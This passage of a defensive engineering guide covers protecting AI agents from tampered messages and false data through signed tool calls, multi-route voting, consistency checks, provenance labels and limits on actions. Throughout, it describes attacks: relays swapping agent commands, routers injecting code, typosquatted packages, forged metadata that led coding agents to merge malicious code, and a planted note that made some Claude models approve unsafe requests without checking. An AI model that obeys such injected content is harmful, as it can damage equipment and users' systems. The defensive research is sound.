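Gaps and repeats also occur without an attacker. Polygon, a blockchain company, warns developers that its notifications may arrive more than once and in any order. It tells them to verify the signature, skip events already applied and refuse any state older than the one they hold. *Event ordering*, from the money-transfer company Wise, recommends sorting events by timestamp, and also by step number for some balance updates. Because a gap may only mean that a message is late, a receiver can wait a few seconds before raising an alarm.

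Sequence numbers don't reveal a missing message until a later one arrives. An attacker who discards "work started" and everything after it leaves no gap in the numbering. Rejecting old messages doesn't help either. If the attacker delays "work started" for ten minutes and the agent rejects it as stale, the agent still acts as if nobody is near the pump.

The contractor's agent should therefore send a signed status at a fixed interval, such as every 30 seconds, even when nothing has changed. The maintenance agent then restarts the pump only if it holds a status less than 60 seconds old that shows nobody at work. Blocking the feed now prevents the restart. A technician could still begin work while the agent holds a status up to a minute old, so the technician should also wait for a signed acknowledgement before starting.

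These limits depend on the clocks. If the receiver's clock is two minutes slow, it will accept messages two minutes older than intended.

A signature may not cover every field in a message. Shopify sends order notifications to agents with a message authentication code computed over the raw body, but the delivery's ID and timestamp are in the headers. Someone who captured a notification could resend it with a new ID and time, and the code would still match. Unless another signature covers the headers, the receiver should detect repeats from data inside the body, such as the order's status and when it last changed.

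### Signing every event or a batch

A typical 64-byte signature adds 32% to the size of a 200-byte sensor event. One signature over a batch of 50 such events adds 0.64% to the size of the batch. But the receiver can't verify any event in the batch until the signature arrives, so the first event has to wait for the other 49.

| Events per signature | Extra data | Longest wait at 10 events a second | Longest wait at one event every 2 seconds |
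|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | None | None |
| 5 | 6.4% | 0.4 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 10 | 3.2% | 0.9 seconds | 18 seconds |
| 50 | 0.64% | 4.9 seconds | 98 seconds |

For the pump, signing every event is clearly better. It adds 32 bytes a second at the slower rate, whereas with a batch of 50 the agent would act on pressures more than a minute and a half old. The real overhead is somewhat larger than the table shows, at 43% for single events and 0.86% for the batch, because text formats such as JSON need about 86 characters for a 64-byte signature.

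Computing time rarely limits signing at these rates. Luo and colleagues measured a median of 57 microseconds for one signature with Ed25519, a common scheme. Their complete signing step, including message preparation, took 1.96 milliseconds, so one processor core could sign about 500 messages a second, one after another. A busy market feed could exceed that rate, and a batch of 50 messages from such a feed might fill in a few hundredths of a second.

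A producer that signs messages in batches should set a time limit for each batch, so that a half-full batch doesn't stay unsigned when the feed is quiet. An agent may sometimes act before the signature arrives if the action is easy to reverse. For example, it could slow a pump on an unverified reading and wait for verification before speeding it up, although an attacker could then slow the pump at will.

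Guan signs a streamed response in batches by means of a hash chain. In simplified form, with H a hash function,

h₀ = H(request) and hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, H(i, eventᵢ))

Because each value depends on all the events before it, a signature on h₅₀ covers the content, order and number of the first 50 events, and ties them to the request. The provider signs a checkpoint periodically and signs the last value when the response ends. If an attacker cuts the stream, the client can identify which part it has verified and detect that the rest is missing.

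A runtime that starts each tool call as soon as its arguments are complete needs a checkpoint after each call, while a runtime that waits for the whole response can rely on the final signature.

An honest relay can break the chain by merging or splitting events. Guan lets a relay that the client trusts sign a receipt for such a change, but the altered stream then cannot have checkpoints, so the client can't verify anything until the stream ends. Guan tested a prototype on simulated providers and relays, so how well this works with commercial services is unknown.

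### sign-c: signing what the agent will execute

sign-c is the defence that Luo and colleagues propose against relays that rewrite a model's commands. It lets the relay go on reading and reformatting messages but exposes any change to what the agent will execute.

It adds two programs, a gateway on the provider's side and a local component, called a shim, beside the agent. The gateway reduces the response to its executable part, c (the tool calls and the finish reason). It writes these in a fixed form, κ(c), and signs

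b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩

where s identifies the session, t the turn within it, and q the request. The shim computes the same four values from what it sent and received, and passes the command to the agent only if they match and the signature is valid.

In the pump example, the model chose write_log and the relay substituted restart_pump. The shim would compute H(κ(c′)), find that it differs from H(κ(c)), and discard the response. If the relay replayed a genuine restart command from yesterday, the session, turn and request wouldn't match the current ones. If it only reordered the JSON fields, κ(c) would stay the same and the command would go through.

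A relay might also remove the signature and make it look as if the provider doesn't sign. The shim therefore needs to have the signature requirement for this route, and the key to use, in advance. It can fetch both directly from the provider's domain over TLS. Where all traffic has to pass through the relay, a signed copy of the shim includes them. The shim then treats a missing or false signature as a failure. The relay can still block the response, but the user will notice that.

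The signature doesn't cover the free text, so a relay can still falsify it. Agents that run code from the text need a wider κ that covers it.

The shim also signs requests. Luo and colleagues define the fixed form by tool calls and the finish reason, so a deployer should confirm that a request's signature also covers its tool results, which would contain the pressure reading. An optional layer encrypts and authenticates the whole body, leaving only routing fields such as the model's name readable. This layer would protect the reading even if the signature did not cover it.

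### How sign-c performed

Luo and colleagues ran their signing gateway on the same open-source relay as their attacks. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, the attack succeeded 74.6% of the time against an undefended agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, but never succeeded with sign-c. The agent completed 80.9% of the users' tasks with sign-c, compared with 87.2% without an attack. The shim also rejected all 411 altered coding responses that the researchers replayed.

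A correctly implemented signature should achieve complete success, so the false rejections and the delay are more informative. The shim rejected none of 694 honest AgentDojo responses, but the true rate could still be up to about 0.4%, or four false rejections a day for an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day. The relay in those tests also made only mild changes. It reordered fields and altered whitespace, but it did not reassemble streamed fragments or convert between providers' formats, both of which commercial relays do routinely. A team that streams its responses should test reassembly first.

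The median added delay was 2.97 milliseconds, against 17,796 milliseconds for the model's own work:

2.97 / 17,796 ≈ 0.0167%

The percentage is so small partly because the model was slow. With a model that answered in half a second, the same delay would add 0.6%, which is still hard to notice.

### What providers would have to do

Installing the shim alone doesn't give a user this protection, because someone on the provider's side has to sign the responses. Luo and colleagues estimate that the provider's side would have to create one key pair, sign each response once, and publish the public key and signing policy on the provider's own domain. A single provider could start without waiting for the others.

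They suggest that providers could eventually put the signature in a response header called X-Model-Signature. The signature they describe would cover only H(κ(c)), so a relay could replay an old command with its genuine signature. To prevent this, a standard would also need to keep the session, turn and request hash in the signed data.

Verifying requests would take more work, because the provider needs each user's public key. Xie and colleagues explain that a router forwards requests under its own provider accounts. A provider may therefore have no record of the users who sent them.

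### HTTP Message Signatures

HTTP Message Signatures, introduced in the first section, is the obvious alternative because it is already an internet standard. It can also tie a response to its request by including parts of the request in the response's signature.

| | HTTP Message Signatures | sign-c | AEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the signature covers | Chosen headers and, if included, a hash of the body | Session, turn, request and executable fields | Request and complete response |
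| If a relay reorders JSON fields | Fails when the body's hash is included | Still valid | Still valid |
| If a relay rewrites the text | Fails when the body's hash is included | Still valid | Fails, unless a trusted relay signs for the change |
| Events within a stream | No specific rules | Designed for reassembly, but not tested | Hash chain with checkpoints |
| Status | Published standard | Research prototype | Research prototype |

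The standard suits cases where intermediaries leave the message body unchanged. The site's gateway probably does, so the sensor service could sign its responses this way today. A relay that translates between providers' formats rewrites the body, so a signature over the raw bytes would fail verification even on legitimate traffic. Luo and colleagues also object that a relay could silently remove such a signature. That is true of any signature format unless the receiver requires a signature, and a deployment of HTTP Message Signatures can require one.

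### Whether MCP or any provider requires signatures

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not require signed tool results. Its list of changes for July 2026 does not include message signing. No title in its list of accepted and final proposals, whose latest entry is dated 5 October 2026, is about signing messages or results.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) now has a final Events Extension, and signatures may come to events before other MCP messages. Smithery, a platform for connecting to MCP servers, offers a preview based on the earlier proposal. Servers send each event directly to an address the subscriber has registered, with a message authentication code computed using a secret the subscriber chose. However, Smithery forwards the subscription request containing this secret, so anyone who reads the request there could forge events, which they could not do with only a public key. Extensions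 are optional in MCP, and this one covers notifications, not the answers to tool calls. The scope of MCP's working group on events also includes ordering guarantees.

Several people have proposed signatures from outside the standard:

- Sharif's draft, revised in August 2026, adds an "mcps" field with a signature, a nonce and a time to each MCP message. Software that doesn't know the field ignores it, so existing systems keep working. The lowest level with signatures accepts a sender whose identity any authority has certified, and anyone can run an authority. A deployer should require at least the next level, at which the receiver must already trust the authority.
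- Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025) is a draft specification for a gateway that includes message signing among its functions.
- Farley (2026), in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, describes signed records of whether a policy allowed an agent to use a tool. They help an auditor afterwards, but they don't protect the tool's result.

Sharif's and Farley's documents are Internet-Drafts, which are work in progress and bind nobody.

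Model providers' current practice is less certain, because the evidence comes from research papers and a provider could change its service at any time. Luo and colleagues report that providers attach no verifiable integrity tags to their responses, which agrees with Liu and colleagues' study of routers. It is worth asking a provider about this before signing a contract.

Two parties can protect their messages without waiting for the standard, though. In the July revision, a tool's structured result can hold any JSON value, so the contractor's server could return a complete protected message inside an ordinary result. The runtime would verify the message before the model reads it and reject any result from that tool that lacks a valid signature.

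### Sending copies over several routes

*MIRROR* (October 2026) describes a keyless way to protect messages between agents. The sender transmits copies of a message over several routes, such as different gateways or brokers, and the receiver accepts the message only if a strict majority of the routes deliver the same copy.

1. The sender puts the message m, with a sequence number and time, into a fixed byte form and computes its hash, H(m).
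2. It chooses an odd number of routes, k = 2t + 1. It sends the message and its hash over t + 1 of them, and the hash alone over the other t.
3. The receiver counts the hashes. A route that hasn't delivered by a deadline counts as giving no answer.
4. If more than k/2 routes report the same hash, the receiver takes a copy of the message that matches it. Otherwise it rejects the message.

The hash alone can't stop an attacker who controls a route, so the guarantee depends on a majority of the routes being outside the attacker's control. If the attacker controls c of the k routes and c < k/2, the probability that an altered message gets through is negligible.

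The proof is mostly counting. More than k/2 routes are honest, and they all deliver H(m), so no other hash can have a majority. It is computationally infeasible for the attacker to find a different message with the same hash. Since the attacker controls at most t routes, at least one of the t + 1 routes that carry the full message is honest, so the receiver can recover it.

This assumes that the attacker has to take over each route separately. Five routes through one provider fail together if someone compromises that provider. With k = 5, a majority is three:

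| Routes per provider | What goes wrong | Routes reporting the true hash | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 1 | An attacker controls one of the larger providers | 3 | The receiver accepts the true message |
| 2, 2, 1 | An attacker controls the smallest provider | 4 | The receiver accepts the true message |
| 2, 2, 1 | An attacker controls one of the larger providers, and one honest route is down | 2 | No majority, so the receiver rejects the message |
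| 2, 2, 1 | An attacker controls the smallest provider and a larger one | 2 | The attacker can have a false message accepted |
| 5 | An attacker controls the only provider | 0 | The attacker can have a false message accepted |

A majority of the routes must therefore not depend on any single provider, region, administrator or account. If one stolen password lets an attacker publish on three of the five routes, having three different companies run them doesn't prevent the attack. Two providers may also rent the same underlying servers without telling their customers.

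### What the MIRROR experiments tested

The researchers rebuilt Agent-in-the-Middle, the attack on one agent's incoming messages, and ran it with and without the defence. The ranges cover four team structures.

| Agents and task | Attack success without defence | With five routes and the attacker in a minority |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, science questions (MMLU) | 20.1–83.7% | 0% |
| AutoGen, programming (HumanEval and MBPP) | 100% | 0% |
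| Camel, science questions (MMLU) | 1.4–89.8% | 0% |
| Camel, programming (HumanEval) | 22.0–59.1% | 0% |
| Camel, programming (MBPP) | 16.4–54.1% | 0% |
| MetaGPT chain, programming (HumanEval) | 90% | 0% |
| MetaGPT chain, programming (MBPP) | 100% | 0% |

In a separate test on MBPP, the attack never succeeded when the attacker controlled one or two of the five routes and always succeeded when the attacker controlled three or more. The researchers say that this result follows by construction from their assumptions, so it mainly shows that they implemented the counting correctly.

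The tests did not check the central assumption that the routes fail independently. The researchers acknowledge that all their routes were parallel requests to one shared backend. In a real deployment, that setup would correspond to the last row of the k = 5 table, where no guarantee holds. The simulation assigned some of the routes to the attacker and left the others alone. It is still unknown whether a company can buy five routes that fail independently.

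The experiments also did not measure delay. The receiver needs matching answers from at least three routes, so it can't act until the third matching answer arrives. The scheme adds no model calls, unlike using a second model to judge each message.

The software in the tests also drops routes that disagree with the majority or miss the deadline. An attacker could congest honest routes until the receiver drops them, and so gain a majority without taking over another route. It would be safer to drop a route only for reporting a false hash that another route also reports, but nobody has tested this rule against an attacker who adapts.

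### Choosing between keys and routes

Signatures need private keys, which someone has to store, replace and revoke. *MIRROR* gives this as the main reason to avoid signatures, particularly when separate organisations run the agents and the software tends to leak what it reads. But a signature reveals tampering on a single route without needing a majority, and *MIRROR* calls signatures the better choice for an organisation that already has a system for managing keys.

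The plant probably has one if it uses mutual TLS. MIRROR needs fewer keys but more contracts, and each route still has an account and a password to protect. For a 200-byte message over five routes, MIRROR sends 3 × 232 + 2 × 32 = 760 bytes of copies and hashes, compared with 264 bytes for a signed message.

Most of the work of managing keys comes after they are first installed. In Guan's design, issuers publish their public keys at a fixed web address, but Guan warns that finding a key there is no reason to trust its owner. The runtime therefore needs its own list of which source may use which key. When a source changes its key, the old public key should remain available until the last message signed with it has expired. The private key belongs in a separate signing program that the model can't access, so that an injected instruction can't make the agent reveal it.

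Extra routes can still help a message get through when one of them blocks it. Adding signatures is more efficient than taking a majority vote, because the receiver can recognise a genuine copy without comparing it with the others. Two routes are then enough to survive the loss of either one, and five would survive the loss of any four. For the contractor's "work started" notice, sending a signed message over two independent routes would be sensible.

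A signature proves who sent a message but not that its contents are true, so it matters who signs. If the gateway signed the pressure reading, the signature would prove only that the gateway had sent it, and the intruder's "true" would carry a valid signature. The sensor service, or preferably the sensor itself, should sign the reading. The contractor's MCP server raises the same problem because it reformats records from a database. Its signature can prove that the server returned a certain service history, but not that the records were unaltered when the server read them.

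## Detecting false data and limiting what the agent may do with it

The contractor's server can put a valid signature on a service history that someone has already altered in the database. The runtime can still check whether the content is plausible and limit what the agent does in case it is false.

Content checks range from comparing a number with a fixed limit, which takes microseconds, to having a second language model read every message. It makes sense to start with the fast ones.

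### Range and rate checks

A range check rejects values that a quantity can't have, and a rate check rejects changes that are too fast to be real. If the pump's sensor measures 0 to 10 bar, and the pressure never moves by more than 0.2 bar between readings, a few lines of code can enforce both checks before the value reaches the model. A rate check would also have flagged the false share prices in the TradeTrap simulation, which were about 60% too low. Shares occasionally fall that far, so the agent should pause and look for confirmation instead of discarding the price.

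An attacker who knows the limits can stay within them. If each reading is 0.05 bar further from the truth than the last, the error reaches 1 bar after 20 readings, or 40 seconds at one reading every two seconds. A check for frozen values is also worth adding, because real sensors fluctuate slightly and a long run of identical readings is suspicious. However, an attacker who controls the sensor service can evade this check by adding noise.

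The pressure check returns only true or false, and both are normal values, so a range check can't detect a wrong result. If the sensor service also sent the pressure reading, the runtime could apply the threshold itself and compare the reading with earlier ones.

### Comparing several sources

A false value may look plausible by itself but conflict with other measurements. Suppose pumps 3 and 4 deliver x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3 litres a second into a shared pipe, where a third meter measures the total. The readings are z = (2, 3, 5). A standard consistency check finds the flows that minimise

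(z₁ − x₁)² + (z₂ − x₂)² + (z₃ − x₁ − x₂)²

and takes the square root of the minimum, called the residual. It raises an alarm if the residual is too large.

| Readings | Best estimate of the two flows | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 (true) | 2 and 3 | 0 |
| 4, 3, 5 (one reading changed) | 3.33 and 2.33 | 1.15 |
| 4, 3, 7 (two readings changed) | 4 and 3 | 0 |

With one reading changed, the first two add up to 7 and the third is 5. The best fit divides this gap of 2 equally, so each reading differs from its fitted value by 2/3 and the residual is 2/√3, or about 1.15. The operator can tell that something is wrong but not which reading was changed, because all three differ by the same amount. With two readings changed to match, the numbers are consistent and the check finds nothing, although the estimate for pump 3 is double the true flow.

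The general rule takes one line. Write H for the table of numbers that relates the flows to the readings, so that honest readings satisfy z = Hx. If the attacker adds Hc to the readings, for any c, the estimate x̂ moves by c and the differences stay as they were:

z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

Here c = (2, 0), which adds (2, 0, 2) to the readings. Liu, Ning and Reiter published this attack, known as false data injection, in 2009 while studying power grids, whose operators estimate the state of the network from overlapping measurements. According to the summary in *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues, 2026), the attacker has to know how the measurements depend on the state.

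With three readings and two unknowns, only one reading is spare. The check therefore catches any single large change but can miss two coordinated ones. Even if the total is protected, an attacker who controls the other two meters can send (4, 1, 5), which also fits perfectly. If all three meters report through the site's gateway, the comparison gives no protection against an intruder there.

Detectors that learn normal patterns from data have the same weakness. Chebolu and colleagues tested one on a hydraulic rig with 17 sensor channels. It raised false alarms 3.2% of the time and caught 82.8% of random corruptions of a single channel. They then paired sets of one to four channels that an attacker might control with predictions the attacker might want to change, such as the condition of the pump. In 64.7% of these pairs, a small coordinated change could move the prediction while hardly affecting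 the detector. An attack wouldn't necessarily succeed in every such case, because larger changes may still trigger the alarm. But a detector's success at catching random errors is weak evidence that it will catch deliberate ones.

The same method can show which source most needs direct verification. In a simpler model that predicted crop yields from five sources, six of the 31 possible sets of compromised sources allowed a harmful change that the detector could not detect. Verifying the fertiliser figures separately left two of those sets, while verifying the acreage left none.

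### When an agent and its checker share evidence

Many designs put a safety gate, a separate program that must approve each action, between the agent and the equipment. In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) studies what happens when the gate relies on the same data as the agent. In a simulated electricity network with 26 solar installations, the agent received requests to let some of them export more power. Exporting too much power pushes the voltage above its limit. The gate predicted the voltage using a model of the network and the same estimate of current conditions that the agent used. That estimate depended heavily on data from the solar vendors' cloud services, which few other measurements could contradict.

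The simulated attacker changed that data just enough to hide the danger. The largest change to any reported voltage was typically about half a percent.

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Network model with a residual check | 95% | 3% |
| The same, with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| The same, with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
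| Asks the solar cloud for four voltages again | 94% | 3% |
| Compares four smart meters with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Adds the predicted rise to the four meter readings | 3.2% | 21% |
| The same, plus a small trial step | 3.1% | 22% |

Asking the same source again was useless because the attacker falsified the second answer too. The smart meters were outside the attacker's control, but how the gate used them mattered a great deal. When it only compared them with the estimate, the attacker could keep the false changes small enough to pass as meter error. The better gate set the estimate of current voltage aside. It took each meter's reading, y, added the rise that the action should cause, Δv, and approved the action only if

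y + Δv ≤ the voltage limit

at all four meters. Adding the same readings to the estimate worked much less well, because the estimate averaged the honest readings with the false ones. When both methods were set to reject about the same share of safe requests, the estimate let through 32% of unsafe requests and the direct check 8%.

The 3.1% applies to an attack designed against the ordinary gate. When Xia designed attacks against the improved gate, 87% of unsafe requests got through. The false data made the solar units appear to be near full output already, so the model predicted too small a rise. Calculating the rise from the operator's own settings prevented this, but adapted attacks still got 20% of unsafe requests through, which is the safer figure to plan with. The 22% of safe requests rejected is probably higher than an operator would see, because every request in the test was deliberately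 close to the limit.

Xia also tested three Claude models as the agent and let them read the smart meters as a tool. He expected them to fail as the ordinary gate had, but they read the meters in 89% to 100% of runs, and none approved an unsafe request in full. Then he added a note to the data saying that verification wasn't required. Claude Haiku 5.5 approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter, Claude Sonnet 5.5 approved one, and Claude Opus 5.5 approved none. The improved gate would have blocked all three. The numbers are small and come from one simulated network and one family of models, but they suggest that agents will often check when they can, and that a sentence in the data may stop them from checking.

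Whether two sources are independent also depends on what has gone wrong. When the network's records assigned a solar unit to the wrong phase, the smart meters carried the same wrong labels, and even the best gate approved 12% of unsafe requests. For the maintenance agent, a second agent that reads the same pressure topic provides no independent confirmation. A second sensor is better if it doesn't report through the same gateway or take its calibration from the same file.

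### Detectors that read tool-call traffic

A plant can list the quantities its sensors measure, but an agent with dozens of tools receives too many kinds of data for hand-written rules. A classifier can learn what attacked sessions look like. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, by Sultan Zavrak, tests this on recorded sessions. The main dataset, RAS-Eval, has 605 normal sessions and 3,797 attacked ones across 80 tasks, such as managing files and calendars. In the attacked sessions, someone changed the arguments sent to a tool, the results it returned, or both.

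Zavrak compared metadata features with content features. The metadata features were the tool's name, a hash of its arguments and the length of its response. The content features were sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of the arguments and the response. The scores below are AUROC, the chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen attacked session as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

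| Features | Training and test sessions share tasks | Test tasks are all new |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 |

When the same tasks appeared in training and testing, the classifier could score well by memorizing which tools each task normally used. On new tasks, the metadata helped it little, as one would expect when an attacker changes only a value. Buyers should therefore ask whether a detector's reported accuracy comes from tests on tasks absent from its training data.

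These scores come from one type of neural network. XGBoost, a simpler method that combines many decision trees, did better with the content features. On new tasks it scored 0.975, catching 92.7% of attacked sessions and flagging 7.1% of normal ones. A second dataset, ATBench, has shorter sessions and subtler attacks. The best method there scored 0.784, catching 61% of attacks and flagging 21% of normal sessions.

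Detection also depended heavily on the type of tampering. In one run with another neural network, the detector caught 82% of sessions in which only results were falsified, but 37% of those in which only arguments were changed. It would often miss a relay that replaces one file path with another.

Another reason for caution about the main results is that the classifier may partly have learned to recognise one model's style. Eight models produced the normal sessions in RAS-Eval, but glm-4-flash produced all the attacked ones. Zavrak found no sign of the classifier relying on style in the metadata but couldn't rule it out for the content.

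The detector also works only on complete sessions, so it can help an investigator afterwards but can't stop the pump from starting.

### Filtering commands that arrive through a relay

Liu and colleagues, who found nine routers injecting malicious code, also tested three defences that a client can use without the provider's help. Crosley (2026) details the results in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*.

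The policy gate blocks commands that download from unapproved domains or install unapproved packages. Anomaly screening scores each command for suspicious features, such as risky shell patterns or random-looking arguments. The append-only log records each request and response, along with the router's address and a hash of the response.

| Type of attack | Policy gate | Anomaly screening |
|---|---|---|
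| Replaced command or download address | 100% blocked | 89.0% flagged |
| Replaced package name | 100% blocked | 50.0% flagged |
| Attack only under certain conditions | Not measured | 50.9% flagged |
| Harmless commands affected | 1.0% | 6.7% |

The log doesn't appear in the table because it blocks nothing. Each entry takes up about 1.26 kilobytes, and a team can use the log to work out later which sessions went through a bad router. The team has to store the log where the router can't reach it.

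The gate earned its perfect score on commands the researchers generated themselves, and only against attackers who didn't try to get around it. It failed every time when the attacker hosted the malicious file on an approved domain, or had earlier placed a script on the machine for a harmless-looking command to run. A list of approved domains also doesn't catch a changed package name. In Liu and colleagues' example, "requests" becomes "reqeusts", which would install from the usual, approved source, so the gate also needs a list of approved packages.

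Anomaly screening detected much less tampering when Liu and colleagues allowed it fewer false positives. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 43.5% of replaced commands and almost no replaced packages. They consider it useful mainly for deciding what to review first.

Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* points out that all three can inspect a command but can't verify that the model produced it. The gate is still worth having because it also works against injected instructions and the model's own mistakes. It should block any command it can't interpret. Crosley warns that in Claude Code, a check that crashes or times out doesn't stop the command, so in a session with automatic approval, the command runs.

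### Model judges and injection filters

Another option is to have a second model read each message and decide whether it looks legitimate. The researchers behind *MIRROR* tested a judge of this kind against attacks on messages between agents. In their main comparison it reduced the attack's success to 0.4% or less, but it also blocked legitimate output:

| Task | Legitimate output blocked, AutoGen | Legitimate output blocked, Camel |
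|---|---|---|
| Science questions (MMLU) | 0% | 10.2% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 0% | 40.9% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 0% | 44.2% |

A judge that blocks nearly half of the legitimate work will also stop many attacks. False-positive rates differ so much between frameworks that a team can't rely on a rate from someone else's test. In a separate test with MetaGPT, the judge stopped only some of the attacks, and the system used 35 times as many tokens as it did without one.

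*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* reports that reviewing models varied greatly in their ability to spot a router's injected commands, and that none of the approaches tested was robust enough. The reviewing models connected directly to their providers, which is a sensible protection because if they used the same router as the agent, the router could change "block" to "allow".

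Filters that look for instructions aimed at a model are cheaper to run, but they aren't designed to detect false data. *LogJack* (2026) tested attacks that hid harmful commands in cloud logs, which an agent reads while looking for faults. Filters from Microsoft and ProtectAI each caught one of the 32 attacks, and Amazon's didn't inspect tool results at all. A false pressure reading contains no instructions for such a filter to find, and a judge that has only the message can't determine the true pressure either.

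### How many alarms are real

A detector's error rates don't show how useful its alarms will be. That also depends on how common tampering is. Suppose a detector catches 95% of altered messages and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and someone has altered one message in 10,000. In a million messages:

1. 100 are altered, and the detector flags 95 of them.
2. 999,900 are honest, and the detector flags 9,999 of them.
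3. Of the 10,094 alarms, 95 are real, or about 0.9%.

In general,

share of alarms that are real = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

where d is the detection rate, f the false-positive rate and p the share of messages that are altered. Improving d to 100% hardly helps. To make half of the alarms real, f would have to fall to about one in 10,500.

Research datasets contain so many attacks that they understate how many of a detector's alarms would be false where attacks are rare. In RAS-Eval, 86% of the sessions are attacked. If only one session in 1,000 were attacked and the XGBoost detector kept the same error rates, about 1.3% of its alarms would be real.

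The pump's topic delivers a reading every two seconds, or 43,200 a day, so a 1% false-positive rate produces about 430 false alarms a day. No engineer will investigate them all, but the runtime can respond automatically by reading a second sensor. If the second check has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, 47% of the readings that fail both checks will have been altered, though requiring both checks to fail will miss about 10% of altered readings. A second judge built on the same model as the first would help less, because the two would probably make many of the same mistakes.

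Repeated tampering is easier to detect. If false alarms on honest readings are independent, three or more alarms in ten consecutive readings will occur by chance in about one of every 9,000 sets of ten. An attacker who falsifies all ten readings will nearly always set off at least three. The pressure check before a restart is a single reading, so it needs a different kind of protection.

### Data that imitates trusted metadata

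Some false data works by misleading the model about who wrote it. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, divide an agent's data into a trusted part, D_T, which the tool produces itself, and an untrusted part, D_U, which outsiders can write. In an email, the sender's address belongs to D_T and the body to D_U. The attacker puts text D_A into the untrusted part, and the model responds almost as though it were in the trusted part:

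LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T ‖ D_A, D_U))

Here I is the instructions and ‖ means "with the following text added".

Technicians can write free text in the notes field of the contractor's service history. An attacker with access to that field could format a note to look like the end of one record and the start of another, with the second record listing the plant's safety officer as its author and "cleared for restart" as its status. The model may interpret this as two records, even though a program that parses the data correctly would treat it as one record with an odd note. The imitation doesn't have to be exact, since models have sometimes treated quotation marks as the end of a field even after the tool had marked them as ordinary text.

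Choi and colleagues used the technique against real products in three ways:

- Web agents: A product review contained a fake "Read More" button with the same ID as the page's "Buy Now" button. The agent tried to read more reviews and bought the product.
- Coding agents fixing a fault: A comment on GitHub, a site for sharing code, imitated a second comment from one of the project's maintainers. The agent ran the command it contained.
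- Coding agents reviewing a change: The description of a code change imitated the result of a review step. The agent concluded that it had already seen the code and merged the malicious version.

The second and third worked against Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Across six models tested without an agent around them, the attack succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time with JSON data and 33.3% to 100% with web pages. It succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that held the success rate of ordinary instruction injection to 0.7% or less.

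Those defences check whether the agent has departed from its task, and here it hasn't. The user asked for the maintainer's fix, and the agent is trying to apply it. Asking the user for approval didn't reliably help either, because the agent's explanation repeated its mistake. Claude in Chrome's request for permission to click didn't specify which button.

| Defence | Stops the attack? | What it costs |
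|---|---|---|
| Training the model to separate instructions from data | No | |
| Filters on the data or on the agent's actions | No | |
| Making the plan before reading any data | No | |
| Random IDs and field labels | Yes | Works only for data in labelled fields |
| Sandboxing, or tracking how data flows | Yes | Someone has to write detailed rules |
| Removing suspicious characters from the text | Yes | A large loss of usefulness |

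The loss of usefulness in the last row isn't surprising, because a coding agent can hardly do its job if brackets and quotation marks are removed from the code it receives. Random IDs seem to offer the best tradeoff between security and usefulness where the format allows them. The attack on web agents failed against OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, because Atlas gave each button an unpredictable ID, so an attacker writing a review couldn't know which ID to copy.

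The runtime can often avoid the problem by reading the important fields with ordinary code. If it takes the author's name from the parsed record and checks it against a list, a forged author name in the notes doesn't affect the check.

### Tracking where data came from

Ordinary code can also record the source of each value and use it to decide what the agent may do. *Agent-Sentry*, from the first section, is one such system. In outline, the method works like this:

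1. The runtime labels each value with its source when it arrives.
2. When the agent produces a new value, the runtime gives it the labels of everything that went into it.
3. Before each tool call, the runtime compares the labels on every argument with the sources that the tool accepts.

*SPA* (2026) describes an agent that follows the user's plan exactly but transfers money to a bank account that an attacker has chosen. The step looks right, and there is no malicious instruction to find. Labels let the payment tool accept account numbers only from the plant's own supplier register and reject one from the contractor's server, even if it carries a valid signature.

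The labels have to stay outside the text that the model reads and writes. Otherwise an attacker could forge them as easily as they could impersonate the author of a comment. *Agentic AI Defense* (2026) protects its labels with a message authentication code. Its example is an image with a hidden payload that one of the agent's tools decodes. The defense restricts such output without trying to detect whether it is malicious, so the payload may still decode but can't trigger a critical action.

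The second step is the difficult one, because once the model has read the pump manual, anything it writes later might depend on it. A strict system would label nearly everything as untrusted, leaving the agent able to do very little, while a lenient one would miss some of the manual's influence. The usual compromise is to have ordinary code copy important values, such as account numbers, from their source so that the model never rewrites them.

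Labels are also only as reliable as the authentication behind them, as the rewritten contact list in the first section showed. And if the source is compromised, the label is correct but the value is false.

### Limits that apply whether or not the data is true

Limiting the agent's actions works even when every check misses the false data. *LogJack* suggests sorting actions by risk. The runtime would approve reads automatically, require a person's approval for any change to the infrastructure, and block general shell commands and changes to access rights. An agent that only needs to read logs shouldn't have a tool that can do more.

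Limits on amounts are just as useful. In Wang and Saxena's trading simulation, a false story made agents put $16,000 or more into one stock. If the stock then fell by 20%, the loss would be at least $3,200. A limit of $1,000 per stock would reduce it to $200. For the pump, the runtime could allow one restart an hour and cap the speed the agent can set. These limits belong in the runtime or the equipment, because a limit in the model's prompt works only if the model follows it.

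The limit should also cover repeated actions, so an agent that orders parts needs a limit on its daily total as well as on each order.

### Which actions should wait

On the scale of consequence from the section on altered messages, actions at levels 0 to 2 can go ahead within the limits. Actions at levels 3 and 4, which the operator can't fully reverse, should wait for evidence that doesn't depend on the same source, path or records.

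| Action | What doesn't count as confirmation | What does |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting pump 4 | A second request through the same gateway | A separately wired gauge, and the technician's own acknowledgement |
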